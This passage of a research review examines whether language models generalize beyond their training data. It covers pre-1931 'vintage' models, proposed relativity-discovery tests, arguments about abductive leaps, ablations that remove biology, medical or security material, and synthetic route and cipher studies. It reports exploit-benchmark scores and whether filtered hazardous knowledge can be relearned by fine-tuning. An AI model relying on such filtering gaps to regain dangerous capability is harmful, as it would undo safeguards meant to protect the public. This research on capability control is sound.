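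The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, which solved only about a quarter at best. The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily as training computation increased. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt.

The distance between the two groups says little about generality, because the modern models had read code in training. What matters is that the vintage scores were above zero. The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. With positions counted from 0 for a to 25 for z, the encoding rule is

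new position = (old position + 5) mod 26

"Mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, which brings letters that run past z back to the start. The letter x, at position 23, moves to 28, and the remainder is 2, so x becomes c. To decode, talkie copied the line of code and changed the plus before the 5 to a minus. For c this gives 2 − 5 = −3. Python's remainder for −3 is 23, so c turns back into x.

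Levine and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. But talkie needed to know very little Python, because it had the whole line to copy. Rotation ciphers are also ancient, so its training text probably explained that shifting the letters back undoes the code. The edit also worked partly by luck. In C, another common programming language, the remainder for −3 is −3, so the same change would have failed on the first few letters of the alphabet.

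With 100 attempts, talkie could also have solved the problem by chance. The copied line contains three plus or minus signs. A model that flipped one of them at random in 5% of its attempts, and wrote something useless in the rest, would still solve the problem within 100 attempts about 81% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.05/3)^100). It would help to know how often talkie changed the correct sign and how often it changed one of the others.

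Even the one-line programs are evidence of in-context learning, since the model could have picked up the notation only from the prompt, but they don't show that it can devise an algorithm in a new language. Some of the difficulty may come from the notation, because old books contain few nested brackets and no lines whose indentation changes their meaning. Researchers could test this by rewriting the same problems in 1920s English, as instructions for a clerk. If talkie solved many more of them that way, its difficulty would be mostly with Python rather than with the procedures.

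### Why talkie trails its twin

On standard tests of language models, talkie scored lower on average than its twin. Some questions required knowledge that nobody had in 1930, such as who first walked on the Moon. When Levine and colleagues removed these anachronistic questions, the gap roughly halved. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

The numeracy result shows that a model can learn arithmetic without the modern web. The model may have learned it from schoolbooks rather than worked it out for itself, since those from before 1931 are full of arithmetic. The halving of the gap is less surprising, but it shows how much of an apparent difference in ability can come from a difference in training data.

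Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of what remains. The computer program that turned scanned pages into text made many mistakes. In their sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, stray symbols interrupt the words and parts of sentences are missing. In controlled experiments, models trained on such text reached only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

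The twin therefore controls well for the model's size and design, but not for the quality of its training text. This matters most for the Python test, because a single misplaced bracket breaks a program, and a model trained on millions of pages with random punctuation may have learned to treat punctuation as noise. A better twin would be trained on modern text with the same kinds of scanning errors added. If it scored much lower in Python than the current twin, scanning errors would explain some of talkie's weakness.

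### Knowledge from after the cutoff

A collection of old text can easily contain newer material. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents containing telltale phrases, but it missed some. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three laws from his New Deal, though it gave the wrong year for two of them. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

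Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but these answers show that later text is hard to keep out of the training data. How much a leak matters depends on the task. A few pages about the war can't explain how talkie learned to edit a Python function, and leaks could only have raised its low score. Leaks do much more damage to tests of foresight or discovery, where a single encyclopedia entry may contain the whole answer.

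Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, adding up the model's penalty on each description and dividing by the length of the text. Events after 1930 were more surprising than earlier ones. Surprise rose most clearly in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. The smaller increase before the 1950s could mean that talkie can partly predict the near future. But the people and disputes of the 1930s also resembled those of the 1920s, and the known leaks come from the same years that look easiest to predict.

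Transcription systems that read scanned pages with a language model make fewer errors than older ones, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts, which could then leak into the training data. The group is building a transcription system for historical text instead.

Leakage can also occur when developers turn a model that continues documents into one that answers questions. Levine and colleagues began with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, which raised talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They also fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this process shapes the model's behaviour in modern ways. After it, a smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on popular websites.

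Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the answers used for training to words found in the historical source documents. That would exclude the word "television", but not a modern idea expressed in old words, and most of relativity can be stated in the vocabulary of 1910. The base model is safer for tests of discovery because it has had no contact with a modern model.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In mid-September, their page still described it as forthcoming, and the project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, lists only models with 13 billion parameters. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

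### Could a model rediscover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested the much harder test of training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He presented this as a test of artificial general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed a broader version, and in May 2026 they and two co-authors described how it might work. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it, and the system learns only from that. The experts describe the problems scientists faced at the time, and if the system asks for the result of an experiment that was possible then, they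 supply the data. The system passes if it reaches a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The committee chooses the breakthrough after the developers have submitted their design, so nobody can prepare the system for that discovery. This nearly meets Chollet's condition that a task should be new to the developer as well. The experts' description of the problem is harder to get right, because they know the answer and even their choice of which puzzle to mention can give much of it away. Physicists in 1904 had many unexplained observations, and part of Einstein's achievement was to see which ones mattered.

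An earlier program, BACON, rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, sociologist of science Harry Collins similarly objects that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted those laws, and that people had collected the observations and separated them from noise.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a simpler version of the experiment by training a model, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and prompting it with evidence that later led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. The newspaper Science and Technology Daily described the results in September 2026, drawing on a feature in *Nature*. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the model's best answers were intriguing, but it mostly failed. Its passages were plausible and in the style of old physics books,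 but they showed no grasp of how the phenomena were related.

One of the better answers concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not give each one more energy, which is odd if light is a continuous wave. Machina Mirabilis suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. Einstein's explanation of 1905 also divides light into packets, but it says how much energy each packet carries:

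greatest energy of an electron = h × frequency − energy needed to escape the metal

Here h is a fixed number, Planck's constant. The equation predicts that light of a higher frequency will release electrons with more energy, and that light below a certain frequency will release none. The suggestion of separate pulses predicts neither. It may not have been new to the model either, since books from before 1900 discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles. Someone who knows the later physics can also pick the promising sentence out of many bad ones, which a physicist in 1899 could not have done.

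The model did not arrive at general relativity, even though Hla's prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, one of the main ideas behind the theory.

### What the failure of a small model shows

Machina Mirabilis is smaller than talkie, and talkie is small by current standards. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Vintage models also lack the long training in step-by-step reasoning that greatly raised other models' scores on planning problems and ARC puzzles. GPT-4.1 solved none of the planning tasks with random names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved most of them, so a weak model's failure is weak evidence about what stronger models can do.

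A small model may fail long before it reaches the part of the problem that requires a discovery. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, gives some idea of how far talkie is from an expert of its own time. Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions, while the modern Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Yet talkie's writing scored higher for authenticity. It can write in the style of 1930 without knowing much of what an educated person knew then. Zhang describes Hla's model the same way.

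The scoring method affects this comparison. When *Chronologic* ranked models by the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, instead of by the answers they wrote, talkie's base version came first in every category. This is partly because modern models tend to give higher probabilities to answers in modern prose. Written answers are the more relevant measure here, though, because a model has to write out its reasoning to derive a theory.

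Tests of discovery therefore need an easier control. Before asking a model with a cutoff of 1900 to derive quantum mechanics, a researcher could give it problems from a university physics exam of the 1890s. If it failed the exam, its failure to find quantum mechanics would show nothing about whether models can go beyond their data. Making no progress on the new theory after passing the exam would be stronger evidence that it can't, but still not conclusive, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity without being limited to repeating what they had read.

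Levine and colleagues mention targets closer to ordinary invention, including a 1935 helicopter patent and the 1942 patent for xerography. A graded series of such targets would be more useful than a pass-or-fail test on relativity, because it could show how far a model gets and whether larger models get further.

The limited amount of surviving text is a problem for larger models. A trillion tokens is plenty for talkie but not for a leading model, and far less text survives from before 1905 than from before 1931. If a large vintage model failed, its developers might not be able to tell whether it lacked ability or had too little training data.

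Another approach is to disguise the discovery and test a strong modern model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. But Gemini recognised several planning problems despite their random names, and a model that has read thousands of explanations of a discovery may recognise it too. Unless researchers use problems whose answers nobody has published, they currently have to choose between a capable model that has probably seen the answer and one that hasn't but may be too weak to find it.

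### Zahavy's argument that models cannot "jump"

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that making language models larger would not be enough. The argument rests on the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Someone who knows that rain makes streets wet and hears that it rained can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who sees wet streets after many showers can infer the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and finds the street wet can guess that it rained, which is abduction, or reasoning from a surprising fact to an explanation. The explanation may also be a new rule.

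Zahavy holds that language models have mastered induction and are getting good at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction of the kind that produces a new theory. The main evidence is Einstein's route to general relativity. In Newton's physics, a body has an inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Its acceleration when it falls is

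a = (gravitational mass ÷ inertial mass) × g

where g is the strength of gravity. All bodies fall alike because the ratio is 1, which experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory gives no reason why the two masses should be equal.

Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. The physicist could not tell this from gravity. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same, so the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is expected rather than a coincidence. Zahavy regards this idea, the equivalence principle, as the "jump".

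The measurements did not force Einstein to take this step. Newton's theory fitted almost all of them, and astronomers attributed the one known exception, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy argues that Einstein succeeded by imagining physical sensations, which a language model has never had, and that AI would need an interactive simulation of the physical world to do the same.

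Zahavy also cites an experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. As Zhang describes it, they gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them. This is good evidence against the strong form of the compression argument. But the model learned from orbits, not text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a model that can write down a candidate law, test it on several systems and reject it.

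The point about missing errors has a similar weakness. A language model learns to predict text, not the positions of planets. By 1911 the available text included complaints about gravity acting instantly at a distance, and the field theory of electromagnetism that made such action look strange. Zahavy grants that a modern AI could notice the conflict, and thinks it could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. The remaining dispute is whether it could come up with those assumptions.

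The evidence on that narrower question has changed since the paper appeared in January 2026. Zahavy describes ARC puzzles as a test of abduction, because the solver has to leap to a rule from only a few examples. The best models now solve more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2, so they can evidently make small leaps of this kind. Zahavy would answer that the puzzles supply the observations, while Einstein had to invent the situation as well. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, models choose their own experiments, but the game then shows them what happens, whereas Einstein had to work out what would happen inside the accelerating box without seeing it.

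*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides a jump into four steps and tests two of them, using 14 models and 259 formal problems. Each problem has only one correct answer, and the stated conditions rule out the usual one. Several models abandoned the usual answer and found the correct one, which counts against the idea that a model must give the most familiar continuation. But the conditions showed that the usual answer was wrong, whereas Newton's theory still seemed to work. Other experiments, reviewed in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), found that models reason fairly well from observations to explanations in simple invented worlds and much worse in complex ones. That decline looks more like limited skill than a missing mechanism.

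According to the same review, one of Zahavy's critics points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that it is possible to arrive at general relativity without imagining falling. However, Feynman's route would not have helped a model limited to 1911, because quantum field theory did not exist yet.

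Hla's experiment can't settle the matter, because the prompts contained the lift. They gave the model the idea that Zahavy considers out of reach, and it then failed at the part he thinks a modern model could do. Hassabis's proposed cutoff of 1911 has a related problem. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper, so the training text could include it. The model would still have to find the link between gravity and curved space, which Einstein made in 1912, and then the equations. Success would be remarkable, but Zahavy could accept much of it as deduction. A test of the jump itself would need training text that ends before the 1907 paper and a prompt that doesn't mention a lift.

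## Removing chosen material from the training data

A cutoff date removes everything written after it, so it's hard to tell which of the missing material mattered. In a training-data ablation, researchers train comparable models with and without a single kind of material and compare what they can do. If an ability disappears, it depended on the removed material. If it survives, the model must have acquired it from something else, and researchers can remove the most likely substitutes too.

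Removing text also shrinks the training set, so researchers have to replace what they remove with other text or train a second model on data with the same amount removed at random. They also have to find all the relevant material, which is easier for a phrase with a fixed pattern than for a subject such as medicine.

### A phrase missing from the training text

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas", though the phrase breaks two ordinary rules. "A" normally goes with a singular noun, and numbers normally come before adjectives, as in "five beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained small models on about 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a person encounters while growing up than to the amount used to train a commercial model. The construction occurred 2,448 times in 11.5 million utterances.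 They then removed every instance they could detect, repeated other text to keep the amount of data the same, and trained new models from scratch.

In the test, a correct phrase such as "a whopping ninety pages" competes with four faulty versions. One swaps the adjective and the number ("a ninety whopping pages"), and the others leave out the article, the adjective or the number. The score of each phrase is

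score = (1 ÷ length) × log(probability from the model ÷ probability from word frequencies alone)

The division stops a phrase from scoring highest just because its words are common. A model gets an item right only if the correct phrase scores higher than all four faulty ones. None of the test phrases appeared in the training text.

Models trained with the construction got about 70% of the items right, and models trained without it got 47%. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words got 0%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, or (1/2)⁴, but this treats the four comparisons as independent. All four involve the same correct phrase, so random scores would rank that phrase first out of five 20% of the time, which is still well below 47%.

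Misra and Mahowald's search program found 17 of 18 instances in a sample checked by hand, so it may have missed about 140 in the whole collection. To test whether the missed instances could matter, they trained further models on text in which they had put 300 of the instances into a wrong order and left the rest unchanged. These models' scores on the wrong order were almost the same as those of models trained without the 300 examples, which suggests that a few hundred missed instances of the real construction would have had little effect. They also trained models on text in which they had changed every instance to a phrase like "ninety whopping a pages". These models scored 37% on the faulty pattern, which appeared often in their training text, and about 43% on the real one, which never appeared there, so something in the rest of the text must have supported the real construction.

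To find out what, the researchers removed other material along with the construction and measured how far the scores of correct phrases fell.

| Also removed | Example | Items removed | Further fall in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar phrases with "the" and other determiners | "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Plural amounts treated as singular | "a few days", "six months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
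| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | – | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text | – | 571,874 | Small |

Phrases such as "a few days" show that "a" can come before a plural noun when the words describe an amount. The models seem to have extended this to "a beautiful five days". Removing phrases like "a few days" from the training data mattered much less when the models had also seen phrases like "a beautiful five days".

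Word frequencies may explain some of the 47% in the third row. In the original text, an adjective was about 14.6 times as likely as a number to follow "a" or "an", which could lead a model to favor "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". But removing "a few days" and similar phrases had almost no effect on the models that count sequences of four words, so learning from those phrases requires more than local counts. Like people, the models that had never seen the construction also gave lower ratings to "a blue five pencils", in which "blue" describes each pencil and not the amount.

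The training text therefore contained the parts of the construction but no example of it. The models combined the parts, which is generalization, though to something close to the training text.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same design to a wide range of constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. For example, they removed sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "the key to the cabinets". They then tested whether a model trained on the rest favours "is" over "are" after such a subject, despite the plural "cabinets" just before the verb. They tested transformers, the networks behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on this study, reports that the removals had only a small effect on either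 type's test results.

This kind of learning is easier for grammar than for knowledge of a subject, because grammatical patterns overlap more. Almost every sentence gives some evidence about the missing patterns.

### Removing a whole subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, asked whether developers could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter removed all of these documents, 8.4% of those in pretraining and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it judged harmless. They trained every model, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on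 550 billion tokens, repeating some text for the filtered models to reach that total.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed biology, and about as well on tests of general ability. A model that scores poorly could still have the knowledge without showing it. This often happens when developers train a finished model to suppress a subject, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the removed subject. The models remained resistant to relearning it after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which suggests that the knowledge was absent.

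However, the filtered models could still understand and apply the removed information when the prompt supplied it. That ability must have come from other training text, so it was not tied to the subject. The models' loss of the facts is weak evidence about their ability to reason, because nobody can work out from general principles what a particular laboratory observed.

A filter that deletes whole documents also deletes harmless text around the target material and misses short passages of it in the documents it keeps. Radford's experience with GPT-2 suggests that these short passages matter. The model was trained on English documents, a few of which quoted a sentence of French, and it picked up some basic French from them.

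Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove medicine while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier labelled every token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them, so the model could not read them either.

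With the tokens replaced, the biggest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical articles no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with a 30th of the computation. When the two methods damaged the prediction of medical articles equally, replacing tokens did less damage to the prediction of biology articles.

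The figure of 7,000 is approximate. Computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size when its training data grows in proportion, so the biggest model would have used about 870 times as much computation as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. The factor of 7,000 presumably comes from extending the trend line beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. They also point out that predicting medical text is a biased test here, because the method directly withholds training on medical words.

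They therefore also gave the biggest models multiple-choice exams. The models trained with filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. The models trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the one trained without filtering when they answered common health questions in their own words.

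Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, whereas we might expect a smaller effect if they were getting better at working out medicine from biology and everyday text. One reason is that much of medicine consists of names, dosages and trial results that nobody could derive. Another is that models of this size reason poorly about any subject. A biologist who had never read about medicine would probably beat chance on the exams, and a larger model trained in step-by-step reasoning might too, but nobody has published this experiment on such a model.

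### Hacking skill without hacking data

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported an ablation on a model about 1,500 times as large, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights and did not want them to advance what freely available models can do in cyberattacks, so it removed security material from part of the training. The resulting model solved 81% of the tasks on a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

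The tasks come from flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. In *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, Antipov (2026) writes that the model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run code the attacker chooses, and retrieve a secret string to prove that the exploit worked. It gets three attempts, with no tight limit on time or tokens.

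The test is probably very small. Constantin also gives a score of 85.7% for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved, and no smaller number of tasks fits them all. If there were 21 tasks, Moonshot's model solved two fewer with the security material removed. The standard error of that difference is about 11 percentage points, so the removal may have had no effect, or one much larger than 9.5 points. Even with 63 tasks, chance could explain the difference. The rise from 33.3% to 81% is too large to be due to chance.

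That rise is the more informative result because it happened without the security material. K3.1 Pro's odds of solving a task were about 8.5 times K3's, while adding the security material multiplied K3.1 Pro's odds by only 2.2. Moonshot attributes the rise to better general programming, debugging and persistence in long tasks. This is plausible, since much of the work of writing an exploit is reading unfamiliar code, running it and working out why it behaved unexpectedly.

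But general skill had not been enough for K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of the model by British and American government institutes. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 did well on general benchmarks, however. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. If the accusation is true, K3 would have learned Claude's general skills without seeing many exploits. If so, specialized examples matter a good deal, which is hard to reconcile with K3.1 Pro's improvement unless its later training developed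 general skills that K3 lacked.

The removal was also incomplete. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training on top. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot removed security data from a middle stage of training and from the reinforcement learning tasks. K3's original pretraining came before both, and its web text would have included many explanations of known attacks. The extra reinforcement learning may have taught the model to use knowledge it already had. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the data from the start, as did Rathi and Radford.

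A third possibility is that the test requires little specialist knowledge because the prompt supplies so much of it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts from their prompts, and K3.1 Pro received the flawed code and a hint. But the hint mainly helps the model find the flaw. The software's usual defences were switched on, as Maier notes, so the model still had to find a way around them, which people usually learn to do from earlier exploits.

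The most likely explanation seems to be that general training built on security knowledge left over from pretraining. This would account for both K3's low score and K3.1 Pro's high one. Moonshot could test this by applying the same later training to a base model pretrained without any security material. If that model also solved most of the tasks, the case for transfer from ordinary programming would be strong.

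### Removing code

Training on code may help with tasks that have nothing to do with computers. Ruis and colleagues found that code was unusually influential for mathematical questions, but their method only estimates what would happen without it. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% on questions about the world. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would rise to about 54, and they are the best results from several ways of combining code with text.

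*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reports that a larger share of code in the training data improved performance on mathematics and tasks with structured answers, but could lower it on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. If the total amount of training data is fixed, adding code means removing prose.

A model might learn from code how to carry out a procedure step by step, which would be useful in many subjects, but it might also learn something much narrower, such as how to pair brackets and quotation marks. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of small models, considers why training on a lot of code helps them write tool calls, the short commands a model uses to make another program do something. These commands consist largely of brackets, quotation marks and colons, which are common in code and rare in prose. Code also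 gives a model billions of examples in which every bracket and quotation mark is correctly paired. A model trained mostly on prose may understand a request and still fail to write the command in the required form.

Practice with the format of code can't explain gains on questions with one-word answers, but it could explain part of the gains on tasks with structured answers. Researchers could separate the effect of format from the effect of procedures by training models on different kinds of code. Settings and data files have the brackets and quotation marks of a program but contain no procedures. If adding these files to prose training data didn't improve a model's reasoning, but adding working programs did, the improvement would have to come from the procedures.

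## Models trained from scratch on artificial data

A filter that deletes material from web text may miss some of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a new model only on data generated by a program they wrote. They then know every example the model has seen, so they can say exactly how a test question differs from all of them. They can also vary one property of the data at a time. However, the models are usually small, and the artificial worlds described in their training data contain very little.

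### Shortest routes on invented maps

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, built an artificial world from maps. Each map is a grid of places with some roads between neighbours blocked. The model receives two places and must write a shortest route between them as a series of compass moves, such as E E N E. It must answer without writing out any reasoning.

Tong and colleagues first trained the model on 10 million random walks across all the maps, including those reserved for testing. From these, it learned which places are next to each other. After this stage, its routes always followed open roads but were never the shortest. The team then fine-tuned the model on shortest routes of up to 20 moves, all from a single map of 2,000 places.

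On new maps, the model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training. These maps shared no places with the training map and differed in size and in how many roads were blocked. The model had never seen a shortest route on any of them, so it must have learned a method that does not depend on particular places. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, an abstract that appears to describe the same study, compares this to a person who learns to walk shortest paths in New York and can then do the same in Paris with a map. The model had more help than such a person, because it had already seen a large number of wandering routes on the new maps.

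Longer routes were much harder for the model on both the training map and new maps. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves of familiar length and gave the model each half as a separate problem.

| | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct as separate problems | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct when both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

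The model did almost as well on the halves of the longest routes as on the halves of shorter ones, so most of the decline came from routes whose halves it could solve. Tong and colleagues call this "recursive instability", a failure to keep applying a rule for longer than in training. The model also solved more than half of the 21-to-30-move routes for which it had failed at least one half, so it evidently wasn't building long routes out of short ones.

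The model may instead have been unable to estimate long distances. Tong and colleagues found that a small network could often estimate the remaining distance to the destination from the model's internal activity, even on a new map. This suggests that the model moves to whichever neighbouring place is closer to the destination. If it has learned to recognise only distances up to 20, it could make a wrong move at the start of a 35-move route, yet still reach the midpoint when that is the stated destination. Checking where in a long route the model makes its first wrong move would help distinguish between the two explanations.

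Models may struggle to extrapolate partly because they have to answer immediately. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) describes models that write out a map of a grid before planning a path through it. These models were trained on problems up to a complexity of 15 but still solved over 40% of problems at a complexity of 25. Without this step, models' performance dropped sharply beyond the training range.

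### What more data and more attempts changed

For a fixed number of training examples, Tong and colleagues got better results from more questions than from more answers per question. With a small training set, the model reached 94% on new maps when every example had a different question, but 82% when each question came with 32 different shortest routes.

The share of the map's places that appeared in the training questions, called coverage, limited the model's success on new maps. Pairing each of these places with many more destinations raised success from 8% to 29% when coverage was 4%, and from 47% to 91% when coverage was 32%. A model that sees only 80 places can memorize the routes between them.

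Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, on about 1,000 solved word problems about gains. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems required as many different sets of operations as possible. It reached 74% with fewer sets and more problems per set, and 72% with fewer problems and ten solutions per problem.

Adding routes of 32 or 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, fixed most of the trouble with length, raising success on 30-move routes to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little even in much larger numbers, and routes of 80 moves made the model worse. The model needed very few examples to learn longer routes, but once the training data included 32-move routes, a 30-move route was no longer beyond its range.

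Giving the model ten attempts and keeping the shortest route improved its success at every length, but success still fell as routes got longer. Bad luck on a single attempt therefore does not fully explain the failures.

### Letters rearranged by rule

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more negative result from experiments with strings of letters. The experiments use two main operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

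When the models had been trained on the pair of operations being tested, they solved every problem. When they had been trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they solved 0.01%. The fourth pair was moving the first letter to the end twice, which turns ABCD into BCDA and then into CDAB. The models always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always gave a wrong final answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were copying the most similar pair from training, which would turn BCDA into OPQN.

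Even the 0.01% score was a coincidence. Shifting each letter of ANAN 13 places in the alphabet gives NANA, and so does moving its first letter to the end, so the wrong operation produces the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

The opposite mismatch also occurred when models trained to apply the two operations in one order had to apply them in reverse. They always produced the wrong intermediate string but the right answer, because they kept to the trained order and the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues introduced a third operation for which order does matter, the models got nothing right. Models trained on four-letter strings also solved no problems with three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

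Zhao and colleagues argue that success depends on how much the test questions resemble the training data, and support this with a theorem. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it states that

test error ≤ training error + 2 × B × Δ

B is the largest possible error on a question. Δ measures how far the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 if both come from the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common. The theorem sets an upper limit on error, so it allows errors to grow with Δ but does not predict that they will. On the new maps in the route-finding study, Δ was 1 because no test question could have occurred in the fine-tuning data. The limit was more than twice the largest possible error, so it ruled out no result. The model was right more than 90% of the time.

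The two studies more likely differ because of the variety in their training data. The map model was trained on routes between so many pairs of places that it could not have memorized them all. A model trained on only three pairs of operations can learn each pair as a single operation, and nothing in its training rewards it for treating the two steps as separable. Some of Zhao and colleagues' own results support this explanation. Models handled new lengths better when their training had included a range of lengths, and they quickly learned a missing pair when it made up just 0.015% of their fine-tuning data.

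### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Small models trained on artificial data, like those in both studies, may behave differently from commercial ones. Tong and colleagues accept that their small models and artificial task raise doubts about practical relevance. To address this, Zhao and colleagues trained models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern at every size. They also fine-tuned two existing models on the letter problems. On a missing pair of operations, Llama 3 8B solved 8.5% of the problems and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01%.

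Size alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. But the two existing models had just been fine-tuned intensively on a few patterns, which can make a model ignore new instructions, as the fine-tuned planning model did on obfuscated Blocksworld. Before fine-tuning, both gave random answers to the letter problems, which suggests that the prompts didn't explain the operations. A more informative test would be to describe each operation in plain English and ask a large model to apply two of them in a row.

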